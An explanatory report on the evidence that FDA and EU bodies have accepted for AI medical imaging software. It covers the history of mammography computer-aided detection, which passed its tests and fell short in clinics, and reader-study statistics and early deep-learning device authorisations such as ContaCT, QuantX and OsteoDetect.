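# What medical device regulators have accepted as evidence that an imaging model is trustworthy

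## What a device regulator decides, and the kinds of evidence it can use

Medical imaging software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) takes an image of a patient, such as an X-ray, a mammogram or a computed tomography (CT) scan, and returns a result such as a warning flag, an outline around a suspicious spot, a score or a measurement. Much of this software uses neural networks, programs that learn from example images which patterns go with which disease. To sell such a product in the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union, the product needs a CE mark, and for most diagnostic software a private inspection body has to agree first.

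FDA decides whether a product is safe and effective for a stated purpose, and European bodies decide whether it meets a set of legal requirements. Both decisions are narrower than whether a model can be trusted, and "trustworthy" is not a legal test in the United States. The first device on FDA's list of AI products dates from 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Regulators therefore have some thirty years of practice in deciding whether pattern-recognition software is good enough to use on patients, and their record is relevant to how governments might oversee general-purpose AI models.

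### Five roles for the same network

A network that scores each screening mammogram by how suspicious it looks could be used in a radiologist's daily reading in five ways.

Triage software runs before the radiologist reads the exams and flags the most suspicious ones so that someone reads them sooner. It doesn't mark the image or remove any exam from the queue. Detection software marks places where the radiologist ought to look, without classifying what is there. Diagnosis software helps characterise a lesion the radiologist has found, for example by scoring how likely it is to be cancer. Some products combine detection with diagnosis, both marking the lesion and scoring it. Autonomous software issues the result itself, without a clinician looking at the image first.

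McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, sorted 104 products that FDA authorised between January 2016 and October 2023 into these roles. Triage accounted for 59% and detection for 19%, but the mix varied a lot by disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull did triage, while the 14 for breast cancer covered every role except autonomous reading. At the time, autonomous reading was used only to find diabetic eye disease. It has since reached breast screening in Europe. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, describes a September 2026 CE certification that lets Vara's software report normal screening exams in 32 countries without a radiologist's direct review.

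The harm a mistake can do depends on the software's role. If triage software misses a cancer, the exam waits its ordinary turn and a radiologist still reads it. If autonomous software calls the same exam normal, perhaps nobody looks at it again until the next screening round. But the radiologist's read protects patients under triage only if clinicians use the software's flag to prioritize exams, not to diagnose. McNamara and colleagues cite an FDA letter warning health care providers that triage tools for blocked brain arteries, a cause of stroke, do not diagnose and cannot rule out a blockage.

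### Why the stated purpose decides what a maker must prove

A manufacturer must state its product's intended use, which covers the condition, the patients, the user, and the product's role in care. FDA judges all the evidence against that statement. Under the U.S. Code, effectiveness likewise depends on whether a device will do what its maker represents "under the conditions of use prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the labeling".

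Under the current rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the maker of triage software must show that it triages effectively, for instance by getting urgent images to the right clinicians sooner. The maker of detection or diagnosis software must show that clinicians perform better with it than without it. An autonomous product has no reader whose performance it could improve, so its maker must rely on evidence of the software's own accuracy. The radiologist's network would therefore need different evidence for each role, even if the network itself stayed the same.

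FDA defended this principle in April 2026, when it rejected a petition from Harrison.ai. The petition sought to exempt triage, detection and diagnosis software from premarket review under certain conditions, and would have let manufacturers decide how much monitoring after sale their device's risk required. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA said the methods used to evaluate detection do not suit software that scores a finding the user has selected. It also said that skill with one medical condition does not carry over easily to another, because each condition needs its own test images and way of establishing the right answer.

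In support, FDA reported that over several years it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of imaging software, each time partly because of faults in the performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers already had an earlier authorisation. FDA was arguing for its own powers, but this record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company that has passed once can check itself the next time.

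An intended use can also be so broad that most of it goes untested. Many scanners and image-processing programs reach the US market with a very general purpose, roughly "produce diagnostic images of the body", based on laboratory measurements and overall judgements of image quality. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), written by FDA staff but not on the agency's behalf, warns readers not to assume that anyone has evaluated such a device for every clinical task. It argues that testing every task quickly becomes too burdensome to be feasible.

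They illustrate the risk with an earlier study of CT scans for cancer that had spread to the liver. Three readers rated low-dose images reconstructed by AI slightly higher for quality than standard images, 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5, but found only 136 of 161 tumours on them, compared with 159 on the standard images. Because the AI images also used a lower dose, the study cannot show whether the dose or the AI caused the additional misses, but the readers' quality scores did not reflect them.

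### How a device reaches the market

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest). Most imaging software falls in Class II. The class largely determines which of three routes to market a product takes.

The usual route is 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance to one already on the market, called the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request. Under the eCFR, it can also make one after FDA has found its device not equivalent to an existing device. If the request succeeds, the device can serve as a predicate for others, and FDA sets special controls, which are tests and labelling required for every later device of that type. Class III devices need premarket approval, the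 most demanding route, which requires the manufacturer to supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 AI devices on FDA's list in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) are in radiology. About 96% of the devices (1,553) came through the 510(k) route, by comparison with an older device. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Annual authorisations rose from 6 in 2015 to 335 in 2025.

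Not all of the 1,230 radiology devices on FDA's list look for disease. The largest single group in the July 2025 update was general image-processing software. FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

The legal standard behind these routes is "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. It comes from a regulation that FDA first issued in 1978, cited here from the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). A device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when used as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. FDA may rely only on "valid scientific evidence", which ranges from well-controlled trials to well-documented case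 histories. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinion don't qualify, although FDA can still use them to identify a device that looks questionable.

The factors FDA must weigh include a device's reliability, but not whether anyone understands how it arrives at its output. The evidence for a 510(k) device has to show that it is as safe and effective as its predicate, so assurance about the device depends partly on the predicate, which may itself have been cleared through the same kind of comparison.

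The European Union has no central agency that authorises devices as FDA does. A manufacturer declares that its product meets EU device law and then applies the CE mark, which allows it to sell the product throughout the single market. For all but the lowest-risk products, a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state designates for this work, must first assess the manufacturer's case. The material it examines includes the clinical evaluation, the manufacturer's documented argument that clinical data support the product's stated purpose.

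### How to read an accuracy figure

Testers score a model by comparing its output with a reference standard, the answer they treat as true. This might be a biopsy result, a different kind of scan, or the agreement of several experts. Four measures based on this comparison recur throughout the regulatory record.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is what a patient with a positive result wants to know. Most networks produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds.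 The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Writing *p* for the share of people who have it:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

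Take software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run it on 10,000 people in two settings.

| | Half have the disease | 0.5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,500 | 45 |
| People without the disease | 5,000 | 9,950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 500 | 995 |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | about 4% |
| Negative results that are right | 90% | 99.9% |

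The software is the same in both columns. In the second, which is closer to screening, about 24 of every 25 positive results are false. Negative results are almost always correct, but they would be even if the software called every patient healthy. The AUC would be the same in both columns because it does not depend on how common the disease is.

This matters for approval because test sets often contain a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic sees. Ordinary screening yields too few of these cases to measure sensitivity precisely. If 0.5% of exams show disease, ten thousand exams would yield only 50 diseased cases, and a sensitivity of 90% measured on 50 cases could reflect a true value from about 78% to 97%. FDA's rule for software that combines detection with diagnosis therefore permits manufacturers to add cases, but only to get enough from important groups, such as patients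 with a second disease or images from a particular type of scanner. To work out how likely an alarm is to be correct in practice, a reader has to redo the calculation with the clinic's own rate of disease.

### Four kinds of evidence

An explanation is output meant to show why the model gave a particular result. It might be a heatmap over the part of the image that most affected the result, a similar case from the training data, or a short description of a lesion's shape. Transparency, by contrast, is general information about the device, such as who was in the test set. McNamara and colleagues found that "none" was the most common type of explanation among the 104 products they studied, largely because triage tools do not mark the image. An explanation may help a clinician catch an error, but it does not by itself establish how often errors occur.

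Clinical validation measures how often errors occur, and it takes three forms. In a standalone test, the manufacturer runs the model on images with known answers, without a clinician. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software. A prospective trial enrols patients as they arrive and tracks what happens when the software runs on their images. Each form costs more than the one before and more closely resembles real care. Delfino and colleagues point out that the results of even a good test on a specific task may hold only under that test's conditions, such as the scanner settings, the software version or the patient history given to readers.

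Post-market surveillance covers devices after they are sold. US manufacturers must monitor harmful events, report corrections and removals, and recall faulty products. FDA can also order further study of a Class II or III device if, for example, its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Imaging software is hard to monitor this way because a wrong answer may not look wrong. When FDA denied an exemption request for radiology AI devices in April 2026, it noted that a physician cannot tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the limits of post-market monitoring were among the agency's reasons for keeping premarket review.

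A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input and does not change in use unless the manufacturer releases a new version. Locking is a property of the product rather than evidence about it, but the test results depend on it because they describe only the version that was tested. The 1978 regulation already had a similar requirement that a well-controlled investigation use a device "standardized in its composition or design and performance". The Congressional Research Service describes the US scheme as evaluating a device at a point in time and expecting it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that wants to alter its model generally has to go back to FDA, unless the agency has already authorised the alteration in a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass.

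## 1998 to 2015: mammography software passes its tests and falls short in clinics

FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, the first detection software for mammograms, on 26 June 1998, six months after the Californian company R2 Technology applied. R2 had built it on research from the University of Chicago. A laser scanner turned the X-ray film into a digital image, a program that included neural networks searched the image for signs of cancer, and marks appeared on a monitor beside the film.

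According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for the device (P970058), the radiologist looks at the software's marks only after finishing a first reading of the film. Used that way, the software can only add to the radiologist's suspicions, so the worst it should do is waste some time and send some more healthy women for further tests.

R2 took the ImageChecker through premarket approval, a slow and demanding route. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) reported that the company hoped rivals would have to do the same and that the poorer ones would drop out. The system listed at $179,500. Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told the magazine, "It's measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist."

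### What FDA accepted as proof

*FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, in Oncology NEWS International, reported that radiologists detected almost 88 of every 100 cancers with the device, up from about 80 without it. The research behind such claims was less direct than the figure suggests.

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) examined 1,083 biopsy-confirmed cancers found by screening. The researchers obtained the previous mammogram for 427 of them, and in hindsight the cancer was visible on 286. Panels of radiologists who read those 286 blind judged that 115 of the women should have been recalled for more tests. The software correctly marked the cancer in 89 of those 115 cases (77%). Separately, 14 radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before the software was introduced and 7.6% afterwards, a difference that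 could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the software could have reduced missed cancers by 77% without raising the recall rate.

Neither half of that study measured whether radiologists find more cancers when they use the software. The first half tested the software alone, on films that radiologists had already misjudged. Sensitivity would have risen from 79% to 95% only if radiologists had picked out every correct mark from the false ones around it and acted on it. The flat recall rate is weak evidence too, because it would also have stayed flat if radiologists had ignored every mark.

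The maker of a rival product, MammoReader, gave FDA the same kind of evidence. Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA's device files, lists a retrospective sensitivity study of 327 cancer cases and a separate specificity study of 300 screening exams.

Better support came from a community breast center in Plano, Texas. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography* describes how Timothy Freer followed 12,860 women through a year of ordinary screening and reported 20% more cancers with the software, with no harm to recall rates. In this design, the radiologist records a reading, turns on the software's marks, and records a second reading. Any cancer added at the second step counts as a gain. But a radiologist who knows the marks are coming may search less hard at the first step, and the design has no comparison group of women whose radiologist worked without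 the software.

### How a reader study works

A reader study tests whether clinicians read better with the software than without it. The organisers first collect cases whose correct diagnosis they know. For mammograms, the usual reference standard is a biopsy for the cancers and at least a year of uneventful follow-up for the other cases. The organisers also "enrich" the set by adding cancers.

They then recruit radiologists, who each read every case twice, once with the software and once without. The second reading may directly follow the first, as in Plano, or the two may be done in random order, weeks apart so that readers forget the images. At each reading, the radiologist scores how likely cancer is. The analysts use these scores to compute two AUCs per reader.

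The organisers must fix the endpoint, meaning the measure that decides the result and the mark it has to reach, before anyone reads a case. Otherwise a company could test sensitivity, specificity, AUC and reading time and report whichever had improved. Innolitics' *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software* lists two endpoints that the study behind a later product had to meet: AUC no worse with the software, and shorter reading time. Twenty readers read 240 cases, and their AUC rose from 0.841 to 0.850 with the software.

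Write *A*(*r*, with) for reader *r*'s AUC with the software and *A*(*r*, without) for the same reader's AUC without it. With *R* readers, the estimated benefit is the average change:

estimated change = (1 / *R*) × Σ [*A*(*r*, with) − *A*(*r*, without)]

The uncertainty of that average has three parts. In simplified form, for *C* cases:

variance = *V*(reader) / *R* + *V*(case) / *C* + *V*(reader × case) / (*R* × *C*)

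*V*(reader) is there because some radiologists gain more than others, so a different panel would have given a different answer. *V*(case) reflects the fact that the software does well on some images and badly on others. Every reader in the study shares the same images, so an easy set lifts everyone's change together, and recruiting more readers does nothing to average that out. The interaction part covers what is particular to one reader with one image, as when a mark alerts one radiologist to a faint mass and distracts another. (The full formulas treat diseased and healthy cases separately, because AUC compares one group with the other.)

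An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Five radiologists read 200 cases, half of them cancers.

| Reader (invented) | AUC without | AUC with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.85 | +0.03 |

Suppose *V*(reader) is 0.0003, *V*(case) is 0.052 and *V*(reader × case) is 0.08. The three parts of the variance are then 0.00006, 0.00026 and 0.00008. They add up to 0.0004, so the standard error, which is the square root of that sum, is 0.02. Suppose also that the endpoint requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above zero.

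| Design (invented) | Standard error | 95% interval for the change | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 readers, 200 cases | 0.020 | −0.009 to 0.069 | missed |
| 20 readers, 200 cases | 0.017 | −0.004 to 0.064 | missed |
| 5 readers, 800 cases | 0.012 | 0.006 to 0.054 | met |

In this example, quadrupling the number of readers barely helps, while quadrupling the number of cases turns a failing result into a passing one. With other variances, adding readers could help more than adding cases. An analysis that treated readers as the only source of random variation would omit the largest part of the variance here and make the result look far more certain than it is.

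Even a sound reader study's result depends on its cases and readers. In a clearance summarised by Innolitics, readers' scores rose from 0.769 to 0.798 with another breast product, compared with 0.866 to 0.887 for the predicate. The unaided scores are so far apart that the two studies can't have used equally hard cases and equally skilled readers, so comparing the gains is little help in judging which product is better.

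### Payment came before the practice data

In 2001, three years after approval, radiologists used the software on less than 5% of US screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Congress had by then told Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to cover it, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using the software on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and in 2012 they used it on 83% of those in the network of screening registries that Lehman's team studied. Medicare was paying roughly $7 an exam for its use and many private insurers over $20, which came to more than $400 million a year.

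FDA had decided that the software was safe and effective for its stated purpose, but nobody had shown that it helped in ordinary practice. Clinics that were paid for each use had little reason to wait for that evidence.

### Two large studies of ordinary practice

The first large study of the software in clinics, led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. Ridley predicted in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* that it would rock the mammography community. Fenton's team linked mammogram records from 43 facilities in Washington state, New Hampshire and Colorado to cancer registries. The 1998 to 2002 data covered 222,135 women, 429,345 mammograms and 2,351 cancers diagnosed within a year of a screen. Seven facilities adopted detection software during that time, and all seven used the ImageChecker.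 The researchers could therefore compare each facility's results before and after adoption, and compare them with results from the 36 facilities that never adopted the software.

Lehman and colleagues repeated the study with newer equipment. They analyzed 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, which 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used the software for about four-fifths of the mammograms. Of the women, 3,159 were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening.

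| | 1998–2002, before adoption | 1998–2002, after adoption | 2003–2009, without | 2003–2009, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled per 100 exams | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

In the earlier data, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by 20%, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, since only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. After adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. Fenton's team estimated that the software led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer it helped find.

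That additional cancer might well be ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, which does harm much more slowly than invasive cancer. Its share of the cancers found at the seven facilities rose from 28% to 37% with the software. Lehman's team also found more of these lesions with the software, 1.2 per 1,000 exams compared with 0.9 without it, but no more invasive cancers.

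Lehman's most troubling result comes from 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, for instance because they worked at several sites. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. Comparing radiologists with themselves addresses the objection that weaker readers might have been the ones using the software. But these radiologists used it for most of their exams, which left relatively few unaided exams for comparison, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution in interpreting this subgroup finding.

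Both studies are observational. Fenton's study recorded which facilities had the software but not whether the radiologist used it on a given exam, and the facilities that adopted it may have changed in other ways at the same time. In Lehman's study, radiologists may have used the software more on harder images. The problems in either study could hide a modest benefit, but it would take a lot of bias to hide the 20% gain reported from Plano. In Lehman's study, the adjusted odds ratio for finding a cancer with the software, compared with without it, was 0.99, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.15.

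### Why the promise did not carry over

Test sets enriched with cancers explain much of the gap between the software's results in tests and in clinics. In a 2003 reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds after a normal result. With the software, correct calls on the cancers rose from 190 to 248 out of 589 readings, and false recalls rose from 287 to 405 out of 1,691. That is about two extra false recalls for each extra correct call, a ratio that looks favorable in a set where about a quarter of the cases are cancers.

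If the same two changes held in ordinary screening, with five cancers per 1,000 women, the software would help find about half an extra cancer and add 69 false alarms per 1,000 exams, or 140 false alarms for each extra cancer. This is close to Fenton's estimate of 157, though the match is partly luck, because the reader study used unusually hard cancers and its readers recalled far more cases than radiologists do at work. The reader study's results for sensitivity and specificity were not wrong, but its mix of cases made the number of false alarms per extra cancer look about 70 times lower than it would be in a clinic.

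False marks explain that drawback. In the same study, the software marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. Lehman and colleagues assume, optimistically, that it helps find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and calculate that a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists who follow up many of these marks will recall more women, as in Fenton's figures. Those who have learned to dismiss them will also dismiss some correct ones, and then the software makes little difference, good or bad. The second pattern fits Lehman's data better. It also fits a later reader study from a large trial of digital mammography, in which Lehman and colleagues report that the marks neither improved nor worsened radiologists' interpretations.

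There is also evidence that the software changed how radiologists treated the places it left unmarked. Patient Care reports an experiment in which overall sensitivity for cancers that appeared within a year was about the same without the software (63.2%) as with it (62%). Sensitivity also barely changed for lesions the software had marked (82.7% without it and 83.1% with it), but for lesions it had not marked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% without the software to 30.1% with it. Radiologists seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, which the approved way of using the device was supposed to prevent.

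Outdated algorithms are a less convincing explanation for the poor results. beudamed's *P970058 S002*, an entry in a database of device records, shows that FDA approved new software from R2 in January 1999 that greatly reduced unnecessary marks. beudamed's *P970058 S006* records another such change in April 2000. Some of Fenton's exams may therefore reflect versions that clinics soon replaced. But Lehman's data begin in 2003, after both updates, and the cancer detection rate was still no higher with the software. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software, to allow for learning, did not change that result. Better versions may help to explain why the extra recalls disappeared, but they did not produce a benefit.

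This software predates deep learning, the method behind today's products, in which large networks learn their own image features from very many examples. The ImageChecker contained neural networks, but of a much older and smaller kind. Its failure in clinics is no evidence that current software fails there, and recent randomised trials have tested part of that question directly. The finding about evidence still applies, because the software's ability to mark cancers on selected films did not predict what radiologists would do with the marks.

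### The case for the software

The software had defenders. A year after Fenton's study, Yee, in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reported on research that found better sensitivity with a small increase in recalls, and presented it as a rebuttal. Lehman and colleagues list several published replies from radiologists and imaging scientists, including a 2009 article in *Radiology* arguing that the weight of the evidence favoured the software.

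One reply to these findings is that sensitivity can understate the software's benefit. Studies like Fenton's count a cancer only if a doctor diagnoses it within a year of the screen. In a hypothetical clinic, 100 cancers would surface within that year, and radiologists find 80 of them at screening. Software then helps them find ten more that would otherwise have surfaced after the year ended. Detections rise by an eighth, but sensitivity rises only from 80% to 82%, because the ten are added to both the cancers detected and the total counted. The point is correct and is a good reason to look at cancers found per 1,000 exams instead, but that rate did not improve in either study.

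The defenders' best evidence is a randomised trial, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008). The trial assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to have their films read by two people, by one person with the software, or in both ways. Most had both. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with the software found 198 but recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. If adding a second reader improves screening, and the software can replace that reader, then adding the software improves screening too.

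The inference is reasonable for English screening, where two people read each film. American screening normally used one reader, and the software assisted that reader rather than replacing a second one. The trial had no group with a single unaided reader, so it didn't measure the benefit that American insurers were paying for. A review of ten studies, published the same year and cited by Lehman and colleagues, found more recalls with the software than without it, but no significant increase in cancers detected.

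Fenton's team estimated that a trial large enough to settle the question in the United States would need about 750,000 mammograms. In an editorial accompanying their study, quoted by MDedge, the radiologist Ferris Hall agreed that larger controlled trials were needed but expected them to be "expensive, controversial, indeterminate, or quickly passé". In a 2015 commentary on Lehman's results, Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering the software, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

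### FDA asks for reader studies, then lowers the class

FDA consulted its outside advisers about detection software in March 2008 and November 2009. In July 2012, FDA (2012) announced two guidances, which are nonbinding recommendations. One covered 510(k) applications for detection software, and the other, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2012), covered how to test such software with clinicians.

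FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), describes a "complex relationship" between the software's output and the clinician. It tells manufacturers to consider when the marks appear, what they look like, how many there are, and whether readers know which abnormalities the software can mark. The 1998 evidence had left out these factors. The guidance recommends a well-controlled study, especially when readers work in a laboratory, because clinical conditions are hard to reproduce there. It mentions trials under real conditions as an option but accepts that they may be impractical for rare diseases. FDA describes the September 2022 changes as minor updates to reflect a new rule on software classification.

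By then FDA had changed the software's legal category. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018) proposed moving detection software for mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays from Class III to Class II, so that manufacturers could use 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. FDA had approved 11 such devices since 1998 and already treated similar software for CT scans as Class II. The agency argued that special controls could manage the risks and that the change would reduce the burden on industry. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) made the change final, effective 21 February 2020.

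One of the special controls requires stronger evidence than FDA had for the ImageChecker. The manufacturer must supply test results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". It must also test enough cases from important subgroups and describe in the labelling where the device is likely to fail. The practice studies suggest that software can mark cancers without helping radiologists, and FDA made evidence of that help a legal requirement when it lowered the class. Class III had not offered much protection, since the ImageChecker had gone through premarket approval.

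The agency's reasoning about safety is harder to defend. A commenter asked it to require data from clinical use after sale, to compare with the results from before sale. FDA refused, saying that it had received no incident reports about these devices in ten years, had seen no other warning signs, and had not required postmarket studies in nearly 20 years of regulating them. But beudamed's *P970058 S003* records that FDA approved a protocol for a post-approval study of the ImageChecker in February 1999, though that may fall just outside the period FDA meant.

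Incident reports are poorly suited to detecting this problem. When software raises the recall rate from 10% to 13%, each additional woman recalled has had an ordinary false alarm, and no doctor can tell which false alarms the software caused. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the software did not mark also has no reason to report the software. Researchers found the extra recalls and biopsies that Fenton reported only because they linked hundreds of thousands of exams to cancer registries. The ten quiet years that FDA cited began around 2008, when radiologists were already using the software on most screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

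FDA's 2018 proposal cites Fenton's 2013 study of Medicare patients and a 2004 study of recall rates, and it lists unnecessary biopsies among the risks. But it does not cite the 2007 study or Lehman's, both of which directly tested whether the software improved accuracy in ordinary American practice. FDA proposed to control the risk of false results mainly through reader studies and better labelling.

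Under the 2018 proposal, comparing a new device with its predicate on one set of images may be enough when the two have the same purpose but different technology. The new device could then reach the market by matching the older one, even if nobody had shown that the older one helped radiologists find more cancers in a clinic.

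## The United States from 2017: the tests set for deep learning devices

Between July 2017 and May 2018, FDA authorised four imaging products that had no suitable predicate. QuantX helps radiologists judge whether a spot on a breast MRI scan is cancer. ContaCT alerts a specialist to a possible stroke. IDx-DR tests people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician reading the images, and OsteoDetect marks broken wrists on X-rays. FDA used the De Novo route for all four, so it also set special controls for later products of each type. A fifth decision, in 2025, authorised Clairity Breast, which predicts cancer years ahead.

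| Product | Who checks the output | Main study | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT | A radiologist reads every scan anyway | Software alone, 300 stored scans | Sensitivity 87.8%, specificity 89.6% |
| QuantX | A radiologist decides after seeing the score | 19 readers, 111 stored scans | AUC from 0.706 to 0.758 |
| OsteoDetect | A clinician decides with the mark in view | 24 readers, 200 stored cases | AUC from 0.840 to 0.889 |
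| IDx-DR | Nobody reads the images | 900 patients enrolled at 10 clinics | Sensitivity 87.4%, specificity 89.5% |
| Clairity Breast | Nobody can check the score by eye | 77,511 stored exams with later outcomes | AUC 0.70 |

In the first four decisions, the less a clinician checked the software's output, the more demanding the study was. The type of algorithm mattered much less. QuantX combines measurements chosen by its designers, such as how round a lesion is, while OsteoDetect uses deep learning. FDA required similar evidence from both that clinicians read images better with the software.

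### Two reader studies with almost the same gain

When a radiologist clicks on a lesion, QuantX outlines it, scores it and shows similar lesions whose diagnosis is known. According to FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *QuantX*, 19 radiologists tested the software on 111 scans, 54 of them with cancer. Each radiologist scored the lesion before and after turning on QuantX's full output.

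The study's success depended on how the analysts drew the ROC curve. With a smooth fitted curve, the average gain in AUC was 0.052, with a p-value of 0.041. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the software had no effect, and the study's limit was 0.05. With straight lines between the points, the gain was 0.049 and the p-value 0.055. The company's protocol included both calculations but didn't specify which would decide the result. FDA concluded that the study "marginally met" its endpoint.

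FDA's reviewers recorded other faults. The company had trained the readers with material that gave an optimistic picture of the software's accuracy, and had reused 13 cases from an earlier study of a similar device. It had also compared several candidate algorithms on data meant for an independent test. On its training cases, the software alone reached an AUC of 0.86. On the reader study's deliberately hard cases, it reached 0.71 when using the readers' own clicks, about the same as the radiologists' AUC without the software.

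FDA authorised QuantX anyway, reasoning that the software was unlikely to make radiologists worse and might make some of them better. It warned that "individual readers in practice may not experience a significant improvement".

Innolitics' *OsteoDetect* describes a study with 24 readers, four from each of six groups that included emergency doctors, family doctors and radiologists. They read 200 cases with and without the software, at least a month apart. AUC rose by 0.049, almost exactly the gain in the QuantX study, but the evidence for it was stronger, with a p-value of 0.006. The OsteoDetect study had more readers and nearly twice as many cases, and its standard error was about half as large.

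With OsteoDetect, readers found 80.3% of fractures, up from 74.7% without it, and their specificity also improved. In a standalone test on 1,000 images, the software flagged 92.1% of those with a fracture. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the software was tested on single images and the readers on whole cases. But the gap suggests that readers overlooked or rejected many correct marks, as radiologists probably did with the older mammography software. FDA announced that both studies had shown better performance by readers, although the 1,000-image test involved no readers.

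All the images came from one site. OsteoDetect did less well on wrists that had been operated on, which appeared in a third of the images. Depending on the view, its specificity was 75% to 78% for those wrists and 93% to 95% for the others. FDA's summary nevertheless describes performance as high in every subgroup.

### Why stroke triage needed no reader study

ContaCT receives a copy of a CT scan of the brain's blood vessels. It traces the large arteries, measures how far the contrast dye extends along them and compares that length with a fixed threshold. If the result suggests a blockage, it sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone.

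Innolitics' *ContaCT* describes how FDA considered the consequences of each possible result. A correct alert brings the specialist in sooner. A missed blockage leaves the patient with ordinary care, and a false alert takes a little of the specialist's time. If the software correctly sends no alert, nothing changes. On this reasoning, the software changes when a specialist looks at the scan but does not affect the radiologist's judgement, so a reader study would measure the wrong thing. The maker had to show that the software was usually right and that its alerts would come early enough to help.

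The company, Viz.ai, used 300 scans from two American sites, about half of them with a blockage. Neuroradiologists set the reference standard, with an extra opinion if they disagreed. FDA removed the pass marks for sensitivity and specificity from the public summary, so outsiders cannot tell by what margin ContaCT met them. The even mix of cases also makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be where blockages are less common. If one scan in ten showed a blockage, about half of all alerts would be false at the same sensitivity and specificity.

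Evidence on speed came from far fewer patients. For 44 scans that ContaCT correctly flagged, the hospital's records also showed when a radiologist had called the specialist. That call came an average of 58.7 minutes after the scan, compared with 7.3 minutes for ContaCT's alert. The alert would have arrived first in 42 of the 44 cases.

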